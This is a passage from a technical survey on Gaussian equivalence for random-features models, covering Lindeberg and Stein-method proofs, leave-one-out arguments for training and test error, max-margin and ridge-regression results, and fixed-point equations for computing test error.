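$$d_{\mathrm{MS}}(P,\hat P)=O\!\left(\big\|\Theta M_1^{1/2}\big\|^2+\big\|\Theta M_2^{1/2}\big\|+\frac{\|UW^\top\|^2}{\sqrt p}+\frac{1+\sum_{i\ne j}\rho_{ij}^4}{\sqrt p}\right).$$

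For a single $\theta$, the leading parts of the terms with $M_1$ and $M_2$ are

$$\frac{\mu_1^2}{\sqrt p}\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\rho_{ij}\theta_j\Big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad |\mu_2|\,\Big[\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\rho_{ij}^2\theta_j\Big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

The inner sum on the left measures how strongly the weighted sum $w_i\cdot x$ is tied to the combined linear parts of all the other features, and the one on the right does the same for their quadratic parts. Both become large when $\theta$ points along an eigenvector of $M_1$ or $M_2$ whose eigenvalue does not shrink.

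The term with $U$ measures how well the first-layer weights line up with the hidden directions. A single row equal to $u$ adds only $1/\sqrt p$.

The last term uses fourth powers of the overlaps between rows, so it limits them only on average, and a few rows can still overlap strongly. With $p=10{,}000$, a group of five identical rows adds 20 to the sum and so 0.2 to the bound. For random rows the sum is about $3p^2/d^2$, which stays bounded as the dimensions grow. But at $d=200$ and $p=1000$ it is 74, and dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives 2.3, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. So the theorem gives a useful rate of convergence but not a useful error estimate at the sizes people simulate.

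### Replacing one feature at a time

When the terms of $\sum_j\theta_jz_j$ are independent, Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem replaces them one by one with Gaussians of the same mean and variance. Let $S_i$ be the sum at step $i$ without its $i$-th term, and expand $f(S_i+\theta_iz_i)$ around $S_i$. The first- and second-order terms have the same average before and after the replacement because the means and variances match. The third-order term is of size $|\theta_i|^3\approx p^{-3/2}$, so $p$ replacements change the average of $f$ by about $1/\sqrt p$.

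For features this argument breaks at the first-order term. The rest of the sum, $S_i$, depends on the same input as $z_i$, so the average of $(z_i-\hat z_i)f'(S_i)$ does not factor. Goldt and colleagues isolate the part they have in common. Put $t_i=w_i\cdot x$. Every other weighted sum splits as

$$w_j\cdot x=\rho_{ij}\,t_i+\text{a remainder independent of }t_i .$$

With the remainders held fixed, $S_i$ is a function of the Gaussian variable $t_i$ alone, and its best linear approximation is $A_i+B_it_i$, where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are independent of $t_i$. Substituting this into the expansion produces a new term proportional to $\mathbb E[(z_i-\hat z_i)\,t_i]$. For an activation with mean zero, this term vanishes if $\hat z_i=\mu_1t_i+\mu_*\xi_i$, because $\hat z_i$ then has the same covariance with $t_i$ as $z_i$ does. If $\hat z_i$ were independent noise with the same variance as $z_i$, the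 term would remain whenever $\mu_1\neq 0$.

The remaining terms depend on the square of the slope of $S_i$ as a function of $t_i$ and on the first power of its curvature. The average slope is $\mu_1\sum_j\rho_{ij}\theta_j$. The average curvature is $\sqrt2\,\mu_2\sum_j\rho_{ij}^2\theta_j$, because $\mathbb E[\sigma''(G)]=\sqrt2\,\mu_2$. These are the inner sums in $M_1$ and $M_2$. The fluctuations of the slope and curvature around their averages account for the fourth powers. The variable $u\cdot x$ is already Gaussian, so it needs no replacement and only adds to the slope.

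### Independent random weights

If the entries of $W$ are independent, all eigenvalues of $M_1$ are of order $1/\sqrt p$. The eigenvalues of $M_2$ are of order $1/p$, except that when $\mu_2\neq0$, the all-ones direction has an eigenvalue of order 1, because the numbers $\rho_{ij}^2$ are all positive and add up.

With $d=200$, $p=1000$ and output weights $\pm1/\sqrt p$, the sum $\sum_j\rho_{ij}^2\theta_j$ is typically about 0.009 if the signs are random. If the weights are all positive, the sum is 0.16 and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt p$ rather than $1/p$, so the resulting error, summed over $p$ replacements, does not shrink. An odd activation has $\mu_2=0$, so its bound is of order $1/\sqrt p$ whatever the signs. A ReLU has $\mu_2\approx0.28$, and its bound is of this order only if the sum of the output weights is small. Goldt and colleagues state the condition as $\sum_j\theta_j=O(1/p)$,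 but their bound gives the same rate when the sum is of order 1, as it is with random signs.

When all the output weights are equal, $\theta$ points along the covariance spike described earlier, which comes from differences in the inputs' length. At $d=200$ and $p=1000$, the spike adds about 0.40 to a variance of 0.34. The squared length is a sum over 200 coordinates and is nearly Gaussian, so the projection is nearly Gaussian too. But the linear-plus-noise surrogate, which the proof substitutes for the features, underestimates the projection's variance by more than half, and two Gaussians whose variances differ by 0.40 are 0.20 apart. For random weights, the condition on the sum is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the projection to be close to a Gaussian with the correct covariance.

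### Weights with a common overlap

In the other example of Goldt and colleagues, $d\ge p$ and every pair of rows has the same overlap $\rho_{ij}=c/\sqrt p$, where $c$ is a constant. One can build such weights by giving every row a component $a$ along one shared direction $e$, with $a^2=c/\sqrt p$, and putting the rest of each row along its own separate direction. At $p=1000$ and $c=1$ the overlap is 0.03, no larger than the typical overlap of random rows in 1000 dimensions, but here all the overlaps have the same sign.

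Along the all-ones direction, $M_1$ has an eigenvalue of order $\sqrt p$ and $M_2$ has one of order 1. Their other eigenvalues are at most of order $1/\sqrt p$ and $1/p$, respectively. Output weights with a small sum again give a bound of order $1/\sqrt p$. Here the condition also applies to odd activations, since the large eigenvalue of $M_1$ comes from $\mu_1$.

Here a projection can be far from Gaussian even in the limit. Let $s=e\cdot x$, and take equal output weights and the absolute value as activation, so that $\mu_1=0$. Apart from its mean, the projection tends to

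$$\mu_2\,c\;\frac{s^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\mu_*\,G,$$

with $G$ a standard Gaussian independent of $s$. For $c=1$ the limit has a skewness of about 0.9, against 0 for a Gaussian. The quadratic parts add up to the square of a single Gaussian variable, whereas for random weights they add up to the squared length of the whole input.

When all overlaps are equal, the fourth-power term requires them to shrink faster than $p^{-3/8}$. This is stricter than the $p^{-1/4}$ limit that Goldt and colleagues derive from the eigenvalues alone.

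### Stein's method

Hu and Lu proved a similar central limit theorem by another route, because they needed the error to depend explicitly on the largest output weight. Their tool goes back to a 1972 result of Charles Stein, restated in *Symmetric KL-divergence by Stein's Method* (2024): a random variable $S$ is standard Gaussian exactly when

$$\mathbb E[S\,\psi(S)]=\mathbb E[\psi'(S)]$$

for all sufficiently regular functions $\psi$. If the identity nearly holds, $S$ is nearly Gaussian. To compare the averages of a given function $\varphi$, one solves $\psi'(s)-s\,\psi(s)=\varphi(s)-\mathbb E[\varphi(G)]$ for $\psi$. Averaging both sides over $S$ turns the difference between $\mathbb E[\varphi(S)]$ and $\mathbb E[\varphi(G)]$ into the error in Stein's identity. The method never requires the distribution of $S$ itself.

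Let $S$ be the projection $\theta\cdot z$ divided by the standard deviation that the surrogate predicts for it, and absorb this factor into $\theta$. For independent features one would compare $S$ with the sum without the $i$-th term. Hu and Lu also remove $w_i\cdot x$ from inside every other feature:

$$S_{(i)}=\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j\,\sigma\big(w_j\cdot x-\rho_{ij}\,w_i\cdot x\big).$$

This sum is independent of $z_i$, and an odd activation has mean zero, so $\mathbb E[z_i\psi(S_{(i)})]=0$. Expanding $\psi(S)$ around $S_{(i)}$ gives

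$$\mathbb E[S\psi(S)]\approx\mathbb E[\chi\,\psi'(S)],\qquad \chi=\sum_i\theta_iz_i\,(S-S_{(i)}).$$

Stein's identity then holds approximately if $\chi$ is close to 1. The mean of $\chi$ is the ratio of the projection's true variance to its variance under the surrogate. This ratio tends to 1 for odd activations, which have no quadratic part whose contributions could add up. Hu and Lu control the fluctuations of $\chi$ with the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of a Gaussian vector by the average squared length of its gradient.

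Suppose that all rows have nearly unit length and that every overlap, including those with $u$, is at most $\kappa_p/\sqrt p$. For bounded $\varphi$ with a bounded derivative, and up to powers of $\log p$, the error is then at most of order

$$\frac{(1+\kappa_p^4)\,\max_j|\theta_j|}{\mu_*^2},$$

where $\theta$ is again the original weight vector. For random rows $\kappa_p$ grows only like a power of $\log p$, so output weights of size $1/\sqrt p$ give an error of about $1/\sqrt p$. The single-feature readout met earlier has $\max_j|\theta_j|=1$, and the bound gives no information. The theorem tolerates $\kappa_p$ up to just below $p^{1/8}$, which is the same $p^{-3/8}$ limit on the overlaps as before, but it applies to every pair. Two identical rows are enough to violate it. The factor $1/\mu_*^2$ is an artefact of the method, since an exactly linear activation gives an exactly Gaussian projection.

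Hu and Lu handle the label by conditioning on $s=u\cdot x$. Given $s$, each feature is approximately a feature of the remaining part of $x$ plus $\mu_1s\,(w_j\cdot u)$, so $s$ shifts the projection linearly without changing its shape. For functions with a jump, such as the sign function in the misclassification error, they prove a slower rate of $p^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The argument handles the features term by term, so each may have its own activation. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) uses this flexibility to treat Gaussian inputs with nonzero mean, which shifts the argument of each activation by a different amount. Wen and colleagues combine Stein's method with a differential calculus for functions of Gaussian vectors to handle the cubic and higher parts of the features when $n$ and $p$ grow like $d^2$.

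### Small weights and fresh inputs

Spreading the output weights evenly does not guarantee a nearly Gaussian sum when the entries of the feature vector $z$ depend strongly on one another. *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) gives an example in which $z$ has one nonzero entry, at a random position and equal to $\pm\sqrt p$. This vector has mean zero and identity covariance. If every $\theta_j$ is $\pm1/\sqrt p$, then $\theta\cdot z$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, whatever the signs, so the average of $|\theta\cdot z|$ is 1, against 0.80 for a standard Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari call a symmetric convex set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the gap between $\theta\cdot z$ and its Gaussian counterpart tends to zero uniformly over the set. The shape of such a domain depends on the distribution of $z$. For vectors with independent entries of bounded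 variance, one domain consists of the $\theta$ of bounded length whose largest entry tends to zero.

The input must also have played no part in choosing $\theta$. Suppose we fit $\pm1$ labels by least squares with a tiny ridge penalty, using more features than examples. The fitted projection is then almost exactly $\pm1$ on the training examples, although it may be close to Gaussian on fresh inputs. The effect persists when the fit is not perfect. Hu and Lu trained a tanh model with logistic loss at $d=600$, $p=900$ and $n=1800$, and plotted the projections of the training examples for three values of $\lambda$. The histograms were not Gaussian, and the departure grew as $\lambda$ decreased. Replacing the features with Gaussian ones would not remove it, because the fitted projections of Gaussian training data generally have a non-Gaussian limit as well, as Saeed and Montanari point out. Hu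 and Lu therefore apply their theorem to weights fitted without the example in question.

### Functions close to polynomials

Huang, Austern and Orbanz (2024), in *Gaussian Universality for Approximately Polynomial Functions of High-Dimensional Data*, bound the error of Gaussian replacement for functions of $n$ independent random vectors that are polynomials of degree $m$, or close to one in mean square. To control the powers, they replace each vector, together with the products of its coordinates up to degree $m$, by a joint Gaussian. The error is the largest gap between the function's cumulative distribution functions before and after replacement. When the vectors contribute about equally and have bounded third moments, it is at most of order $m\,n^{-1/(6m+2)}$. For an ordinary average, where $m=1$, this bound is $n^{-1/8}$, much worse than the classical $n^{-1/2}$.

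The slow rate is nearly unavoidable at this level of generality. For even $m$ growing more slowly than $\log n$, Huang and colleagues construct a polynomial and an $n$-dependent data distribution with error at least of order $n^{-1/(6m)}$. For $m=2$ the lower and upper bounds are $n^{-1/12}$ and $n^{-1/14}$, or 0.32 and 0.37 at $n=10^6$, ignoring constants. The degree and a third moment alone therefore cannot guarantee a rate like $n^{-1/2}$. A closer polynomial approximation does not help, because raising the degree makes the guaranteed rate worse. The lower bound is consistent with the $1/\sqrt p$ rates above because their proofs use the Gaussian inputs, the smooth activation and the small overlaps, whereas the construction of Huang and colleagues mixes a heavy-tailed average with a polynomial of Gaussians.

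The replacement leaves a polynomial in Gaussian variables, which need not be Gaussian itself. If all its Hermite terms have the same total degree, then by a theorem of Nualart and Peccati, the polynomial scaled to variance 1 tends to a Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3. The excess over 3 is called the excess kurtosis. It is $12/d$ for the squared length of a Gaussian input, or 0.06 at $d=200$, and 12 for the square of a single Gaussian variable. The quadratic term found above behaves like the squared length for random weights and like the single square for weights with a common overlap.

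Huang and colleagues state that this test is also sufficient for polynomials with terms of different degrees. That claim is too general, because contributions from different degrees can cancel. For a standard Gaussian $G$, the variable $1.756\,G-0.252\,G^3$ has an excess kurtosis of almost zero but is clearly not Gaussian. A projection of random features mixes degrees in the same way, so checking its fourth moment alone would not establish that it is Gaussian.

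## Why training and test error survive the replacement

The central limit theorem applies to output weights chosen independently of the input, but $\hat\theta$ depends on every training example. The theorem also compares the features and their Gaussian surrogate at the same $\theta$, whereas training fits a different vector to each. Hu and Lu's proof resolves both problems, and later work has removed several of its conditions.

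### Swapping one example at a time

It is convenient to multiply the training error by $n$ and work with

$$\Phi=\min_\theta\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i,\theta\cdot z_i)+n\lambda\|\theta\|^2\Big\}.$$

Hu and Lu use Lindeberg's method, but they replace whole examples instead of single features. They replace the $n$ nonlinear feature vectors with their surrogates one at a time, starting with $z_1$, and keep all the inputs and labels. After $k$ replacements the training set contains $k$ surrogate vectors and $n-k$ nonlinear ones. The minimum of the training objective on this set, $\Phi_k$, is that of the original model at $k=0$ and that of the surrogate model at $k=n$.

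A single example changes $\Phi$ by an amount of order 1. If all $n$ swaps changed $\Phi$ by that much in the same direction, the training error $\Phi/n$ would change by order 1 and the equivalence would fail. But a nonlinear vector and its surrogate have such similar average effects that, up to powers of $\log p$, the average difference between $\Phi_k$ and $\Phi_{k-1}$ is of order $1/\sqrt p$, and $n$ swaps change the average of $\Phi/n$ by order $1/\sqrt p$.

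Comparing only the mean of $\Phi/n$ would not show that the training error has the same limit in both models, so Hu and Lu compare the average of an arbitrary smooth function of $\Phi/n$. The function's second-order terms are of order $1/n^2$ per swap, so over $n$ swaps they add up to only order $1/n$.

### Leaving the example out

The training sets before and after the $k$-th swap share $n-1$ examples. Let $\theta_{\setminus k}$ be the weights fitted to these shared examples and $\Phi_{\setminus k}$ the corresponding minimum. The weights $\theta_{\setminus k}$ are independent of $x_k$ because the fit doesn't use example $k$.

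Now add example $k$ with feature vector $r$, which is either $z_k$ or its surrogate. Near $\theta_{\setminus k}$ the objective for the other examples is approximately quadratic, with a matrix of second derivatives $H$. The left-out weights predict $t=\theta_{\setminus k}\cdot r$ for the new example. Moving this prediction to another value $a$ raises the objective for the other examples by at least $(a-t)^2/(2\gamma)$, where $\gamma=r^\top H^{-1}r$. The best compromise between this cost and the new example's own loss gives

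$$\Phi\approx\Phi_{\setminus k}+\min_a\Big\{\ell(y_k,a)+\frac{(a-t)^2}{2\gamma}\Big\}.$$

The minimum on the right, as a function of $t$, is the Moreau envelope of the loss. For the squared loss with a ridge penalty the formula is exact. The minimum is $(t-y_k)^2/(1+2\gamma)$, and the prediction moves to

$$a=\frac{t+2\gamma y_k}{1+2\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, for example, including the example in the training set shrinks its prediction error to a third.

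The new example enters the formula only through its label and the two numbers $\gamma$ and $t$. The number $\gamma$ is a quadratic form in a long random vector independent of $H$, so it hardly varies and is nearly the same for the nonlinear vector and the surrogate. The central limit theorem applies to $t$ because $\theta_{\setminus k}$ is independent of the example. The pair $(t,\,u\cdot x_k)$ has nearly the same Gaussian distribution for both kinds of features, and the label depends only on $u\cdot x_k$. The average of the envelope is therefore the same up to an error of order $1/\sqrt p$.

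The formula also explains why the histograms of fitted training projections described earlier are not Gaussian. Training turns the Gaussian variable $t$ into $a$, which depends on the label and, for the logistic loss, is a nonlinear function of $t$. Saeed and Montanari warn against a shorter argument for equivalence that treats the fitted projections as Gaussian. The proof uses only the left-out projections, which are nearly Gaussian.

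### No dominant output weight

The central limit theorem is useful here only if no fitted weight is much larger than the rest. Hu and Lu bound the fitted weights by $1/\sqrt p$ times a power of $\log p$. The bound has to hold for every intermediate training set, in which some samples have nonlinear features and the others Gaussian ones. Hu and Lu describe proving it as a nontrivial challenge.

The size $1/\sqrt p$ itself is easy to guess. At the minimum the derivative of the objective with respect to each $\theta_j$ is zero, and therefore

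$$\hat\theta_j=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'(y_i,\hat\theta\cdot z_i)\,z_{ij},$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. If the factors $\ell'$ had nothing to do with feature $j$, this would be an average of $n$ independent terms of mean zero, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The label correlates with feature $j$ through the overlap $w_j\cdot u$, but this overlap is only of order $1/\sqrt d$ and so adds a term of similar size. The hard part is that the $\ell'$ also depend on feature $j$ through the fit.

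Hu and Lu's proof uses the randomness of $W$ only to establish this bound. The other steps work for any fixed matrix $W$ with nearly perpendicular rows of nearly unit length and a bounded largest singular value. Hu and Lu left open whether every such matrix also produces fitted weights without a dominant entry.

### The rate for the training error

Write $E$ for the training error of the nonlinear model and $\tilde E$ for that of the surrogate. For every number $c$ and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and for $p\ge1/\varepsilon^2$, the theorem of Hu and Lu gives

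$$\Pr\big(|E-c|\ge2\varepsilon\big)\le\Pr\big(|\tilde E-c|\ge\varepsilon\big)+\frac{L(p)}{\varepsilon\sqrt p},$$

where $L(p)$ grows no faster than a power of $\log p$. The same inequality holds with $E$ and $\tilde E$ exchanged. It follows that $E$ tends to $c$ exactly when $\tilde E$ does. The theorem does not establish that either of them has a limit, so one still has to solve the Gaussian problem.

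At $p=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the last term is about $0.32\,L(p)$, which is too large to guarantee much. The proof also requires that no overlap between rows of $W$ exceed $(\log p)^2/\sqrt p$, which is about 1.5 at $p=1000$. Two unit vectors never have an overlap above 1, so the condition excludes nothing at this size. The theorem establishes the equivalence in the limit, but only simulations show how well it works with a thousand features.

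### From training error to test error

For an odd activation, the test errors agree if the two fitted models have the same variance $v$ of the projection on fresh inputs and the same covariance $c$ with $u\cdot x$. Hu and Lu recover both numbers from training errors by slightly changing the objective. Let $\Sigma=\mu_1^2WW^\top+\mu_*^2I$ be the surrogate's covariance, and define

$$q(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\min_\theta\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(y_i,\theta\cdot z_i)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\tau_1\,\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta+\tau_2\,\mu_1\,\theta^\top Wu\Big\}.$$

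The two added expressions, without their factors $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, are the variance and covariance that the surrogate assigns to the weights $\theta$. The slopes of $q$ at zero are their values at the fitted weights. To see this for the variance, insert $\hat\theta$ into the changed objective. The result is $q(0,0)+\tau_1v$, and the minimum cannot exceed it. Applying this once with $\tau_1=\tau$ and once with $\tau_1=-\tau$, for some $\tau>0$, gives

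$$\frac{q(\tau,0)-q(0,0)}{\tau}\;\le\;v\;\le\;\frac{q(0,0)-q(-\tau,0)}{\tau}.$$

For example, in one dimension, $(\theta-1)^2+\theta^2$ has its minimum at $\theta=\frac12$. Adding $\tau\theta^2$ changes the minimum value to $1-1/(2+\tau)$, whose slope at $\tau=0$ is $\frac14$, the square of the original minimizer.

The added terms do not involve the training examples, so the swapping argument also works for the changed objective. A negative $\tau_1$ adds a concave term, but the strongly convex penalty outweighs it when $|\tau_1|$ is small. The function $q$ therefore has the same limit for the nonlinear features and the surrogate, and so do its slopes. Applying the central limit theorem once more, to a fresh input independent of $\hat\theta$, shows that the test errors agree.

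This step needs the extra assumption mentioned at the start, that the surrogate's $q$ has a limit that is differentiable at zero and that the limiting variance is nonzero. It also loses precision, because two smooth curves within $\varepsilon$ of each other can have slopes that differ by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A gap of $1/\sqrt p$ between minima therefore allows a gap of $p^{-1/4}$ between variances. Hu and Lu state no rate for the test error.

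### What the assumptions are for

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates | Central limit theorem for projections |
| Rows of $W$ independent and Gaussian, drawn without the data | Small overlaps, no dominant output weight |
| Fixed ratios $n/d$ and $p/d$ | Negligible covariance mismatch, only order $p$ swaps |
| Convex loss with a bounded third derivative | Quadratic approximation around the left-out fit |
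| Strongly convex penalty with a bounded third derivative | A unique fit that moves little when one example changes |
| Odd activation with three bounded derivatives | Features with mean zero and no quadratic part |
| Label $f(u\cdot x)$, with $f$ growing no faster than a polynomial | Only one extra Gaussian variable to follow |
| Differentiable limit of $q$ for the surrogate | Test error only |

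The function $f$ may have jumps, so the sign function is allowed. The squared and logistic losses meet the conditions, but the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\,\theta\cdot z)$, does not because it has a kink. Hu and Lu suggest smoothing the kink over a width $\delta$. This changes the training error by at most order $\delta$ but makes the third derivative as large as $1/\delta^3$, so $\delta$ must shrink slowly and convergence is slower.

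Of Hu and Lu's two simulations described at the start, the classification problem with tanh features meets these assumptions on the activation, loss and label. The regression problem does not, because the ReLU is not odd and has a kink at zero, yet its errors also nearly coincided with the surrogate's.

The requirement of an odd activation therefore looks like an artefact of the proof, and Hu and Lu sketch a way to drop it. They first fix the sum $S$ of the output weights and minimise over all weights with that sum, then minimise over $S$. For a fixed $S$, the mean of the features adds the same constant $\mu_0S$ to every prediction, so the features can be treated as centred. Fixing $S$ also helps with the quadratic parts, which accumulate only along the all-ones direction. The remaining difficulty is to show that the approximation holds for all $S$ at once.

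### Training without convexity

Hu and Lu use strong convexity to limit how far the fitted weights move when one example changes. Without it the weights can jump, because two distant weight vectors may have almost equal objectives and a single swap can change which is lower. The minimum value, however, still changes little. Saeed and Montanari therefore bound the change in the minimum without following the weights. They transform the whole feature matrix gradually, using

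$$Z_t=\sin(t)\,Z+\cos(t)\,\tilde Z ,$$

which goes from Gaussian features at $t=0$ to the nonlinear ones at $t=\pi/2$. For centred features with matching covariances, the covariance stays the same along the whole path. They replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, in which weight vectors with a low objective dominate an exponentially weighted sum, and show that its average hardly changes with $t$.

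The result covers the training error for non-convex losses and penalties, and for models that combine a fixed number of projections. For random features, the activation must have mean zero and three bounded derivatives, but it need not be odd. The Gaussian features here have the exact covariance of the nonlinear features, so the quadratic part no longer has to be negligible. The main restriction is that training may only search among weight vectors of bounded length whose entries are at most of order $p^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha>0$.

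Saeed and Montanari show by example why some restriction of this kind is necessary. Suppose the features are independent random signs and training searches over all $\theta$ of length 1. The loss on a projection $s=\theta\cdot z$ is $\big|1-|s|\big|$ for $|s|\le2$ and 1 beyond that. If $\theta$ has a single nonzero entry equal to 1, every projection is $\pm1$ and the training error is zero. For Gaussian features with the same covariance, the average loss of any fixed $\theta$ is about 0.52, and with enough examples per feature the minimum training error stays well above zero.

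With more features than examples and no penalty, the restriction is often unnecessary, because infinitely many weight vectors give the same predictions on the training set. Saeed and Montanari show that if one minimiser has bounded length, another has entries no larger than order $p^{-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha<1/8$. This determines when the training error tends to zero. One application is a network with two hidden layers in which only the weights between the layers are trained, with logistic loss and a fixed number of units in the second layer.

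Their conclusions about test error are weaker. A non-convex objective can have many minimisers with different test errors, so equal training errors give little information about the test error of any particular minimiser. The general result that Saeed and Montanari announced in 2022 concerns the smallest test error among all weight vectors that nearly minimise the training objective. A similar result holds for the largest. Together they bound the test error of the solution an algorithm finds, without determining it.

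For the fitted model itself, they offer three alternative conditions:

- The loss is convex, the penalty is strongly convex, and the Gaussian training and test errors both have limits.
- In the Gaussian model, any weight vector whose test error differs from the expected limit also has a training objective that exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount.
- If we add $s$ times the Gaussian test error to the Gaussian training objective, the minimum has a limit that is differentiable in $s$ at zero.

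The last condition uses the perturbation method again, with the test error as the added term. All three conditions concern the Gaussian model, which is easier to analyse.

Their simulation suggests that the equivalence holds more widely than the test-error theorem covers. They fitted $\tanh(\theta\cdot z)$ to noisy labels with the squared loss, a non-convex objective, using tanh features with $d=100$ and $n=200$. The training and test errors, averaged over 100 runs, agreed closely with those of the Gaussian model as $p$ varied, even though nothing restricted the size of individual weights.

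The same method covers neural tangent features, which come from linearising a network in its first-layer weights around their random starting values. With $m$ hidden units there are $p=md$ features, but the feature vector lies on a $d$-dimensional surface. Saeed and Montanari prove the equivalence when $m$ is proportional to $d$, under two conditions on the derivative of the activation and a limit on how strongly the weights concentrate in one direction.

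### Maximum-margin classifiers

The max-margin classifier chooses the weight vector of length at most 1 that maximises

$$\min_{1\le i\le n}\,y_i\,\theta\cdot z_i ,$$

the margin of the worst training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss without a penalty converges to this classifier when the data are separable. Its objective is a minimum over the examples instead of an average, so a single bad example could change it, and the swapping argument does not apply directly.

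The earlier theorems do not by themselves show that the maximum margin is nearly the same for both kinds of features. For a target margin $\kappa$, let $F(\kappa)$ be the smallest average of the squared shortfalls $\max(0,\kappa-y_i\,\theta\cdot z_i)^2$. The maximum margin is the value of $\kappa$ at which $F$ first rises above zero. The theorems show that $F$ is nearly the same for both kinds of features, but two curves can be very close and still rise from zero at different values of $\kappa$. If one starts to rise at $\kappa=1$ and the other at $\kappa=0.5$ with slope 0.001, they differ by only 0.0005 at $\kappa=1$, while the margins differ by a factor of two.

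Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, solve this problem by writing the optimal weights as a combination of support vectors, the training examples that lie exactly on the margin. They show that the number of support vectors is proportional to $n$, so the solution averages over many examples, which rules out the slow rise in the example above. The margin, the misclassification rate and the ratio $p/n$ at which the data become linearly separable then have the same limits for the random features and the surrogate. This proves the conjecture about max-margin classification that Montanari and Ruan made with other co-authors in 2019.

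The proof requires a nonlinear activation with two bounded derivatives and $\mu_0=\mu_2=0$. All odd activations satisfy $\mu_0=\mu_2=0$, as do some others. The probability of the label $+1$ must vary continuously with $u\cdot x$, which excludes noiseless sign labels. Montanari and colleagues expect the result to hold without the conditions on $\mu_0$ and $\mu_2$, and cite the ReLU simulations in the 2019 paper as evidence.

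### Ridge regression on a given test set

All the results so far average the test error over fresh random inputs. In practice, the training and test sets are fixed, and only the first-layer weights are random. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, treat this case for ridge regression. They prove a formula conjectured by Louart and colleagues, under the added assumption that the largest singular values of the scaled feature matrices are bounded on average.

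The Gaussian vectors here differ from those in the rest of this section. With the inputs fixed, take the outputs of one random hidden unit on all training and test inputs. The $p$ units give $p$ independent vectors of this kind, and the theorem shows that only their covariances matter for the test error. These covariances form the kernel matrix of the infinite-width limit, evaluated on the given inputs. Let $K$ be its block for pairs of training inputs and $\hat K$ its block for test inputs against training inputs. The average predictions on the test set are then approximately

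$$\hat K\Big(K+\frac{n\lambda s}{p}I\Big)^{-1}y,\qquad s=1+\operatorname{tr}\Big[K\Big(n\lambda I+\frac ps K\Big)^{-1}\Big].$$

Averaged over the random choice of $W$, the predictions are those of kernel ridge regression with the penalty multiplied by $s$, which is greater than 1. This factor is close to 1 when $p$ is much larger than $n$, and close to 2 when $p=2n$ and the penalty is tiny. The limiting test error is the squared error of these average predictions plus an explicit variance term for the randomness of $W$.

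The theorem assumes nothing about how the inputs or labels arose, as long as the data matrices and label vectors have bounded size after scaling. The weights can be non-Gaussian if their entries are smooth functions of independent Gaussians. The features must have mean zero over the random weights, and the activation must be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. The Lipschitz requirement seems stronger than necessary. In simulations with 1000 training examples, 1000 test examples and 1000 input dimensions, the formula matched the test error for erf and also for the sign function, which is not Lipschitz because it has a jump.

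Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette also applied the formula to four sets of images, including handwritten digits and photographs of objects, with sine features, 1500 training images and 1000 test images. The predictions agreed closely with the measured test errors for various numbers of features and ridge penalties. The error depends on the inputs through $K$ and $\hat K$, so data sets with different kernel matrices generally give different errors, even with the same network.

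## Computing test error from the Gaussian surrogate: ridge regression

The proofs above show that the nonlinear features and the surrogate have the same limiting errors, but they give no values for those errors. For the squared loss with a ridge penalty, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_*$ from the activation.
2. Form the surrogate's covariance $\Sigma=\mu_1^2WW^\top+\mu_*^2I$ and its covariance with the input, $\Phi=\mu_1W$.
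3. Solve a small system of scalar equations.
4. Insert the solution into the squared error.

In the examples below, the label $y$ is $u\cdot x$ plus independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, where $u$ has length 1. A model that always predicts zero has test error $1+\tau^2$. The mean $\mu_0$ drops out because it only adds an almost unpenalised intercept and these labels have mean zero.

### The fixed-point equations

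Goldt and colleagues give a system of six equations that covers any convex loss. Rewritten for the squared loss and the objective used here, it reads

$$V=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big[\Sigma A^{-1}\big],\qquad R=\hat R\;u^\top\Phi^\top A^{-1}\Phi u,$$

$$Q=\hat R^2\,u^\top\Phi^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-1}\Phi u+\frac{\hat Q}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big[\Sigma^2A^{-2}\big],$$

$$\hat V=\hat R=\frac1{1+V},\qquad \hat Q=\frac{E}{(1+V)^2},$$

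with $A=\lambda I+\hat V\Sigma$ and the test error $E=1+\tau^2-2R+Q$.

| Unknown | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V$ | Sensitivity of a prediction to its own label. Adding an example to the training set divides its prediction error by $1+V$ |
| $R$ | Covariance of the fitted prediction with $u\cdot x$ on new inputs |
| $Q$ | Variance of the fitted prediction on new inputs |
| $\hat V$ | Curvature that the data add to the objective, as a multiple of $\Sigma$ |
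| $\hat R$ | Strength of the data's pull on the weights towards the target |
| $\hat Q$ | Strength of the random pull that comes from having finitely many examples |

The leave-one-out argument explains the factor $1+V$, which is the $1+2\gamma$ found there. Each example has less influence once the model has partly fitted it, so $n$ examples constrain the weights only as much as $n/(1+V)$ independent ones would.

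Substituting $\hat V=1/(1+V)$ gives an equation in $V$ alone, which can be solved by iteration. Then $R$ follows directly, and $Q$ and $E$ satisfy two linear equations. The traces depend only on the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, which can be obtained numerically or from the Marchenko–Pastur law. For other convex losses, the equations for $V$, $R$ and $Q$ keep their form, but those for $\hat V$, $\hat R$ and $\hat Q$ become averages over the label and a Gaussian prediction.

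The published version's test error is half the one used here. A line beneath its system of equations has a misprint that sets $V$ equal to the target's variance minus $Q$. In the equivalent system of Gerace and colleagues, $V$ is a separate unknown. In the ReLU example below, $V$ is 0.63, while the misprinted line would give 0.38.

### Infinite width by hand

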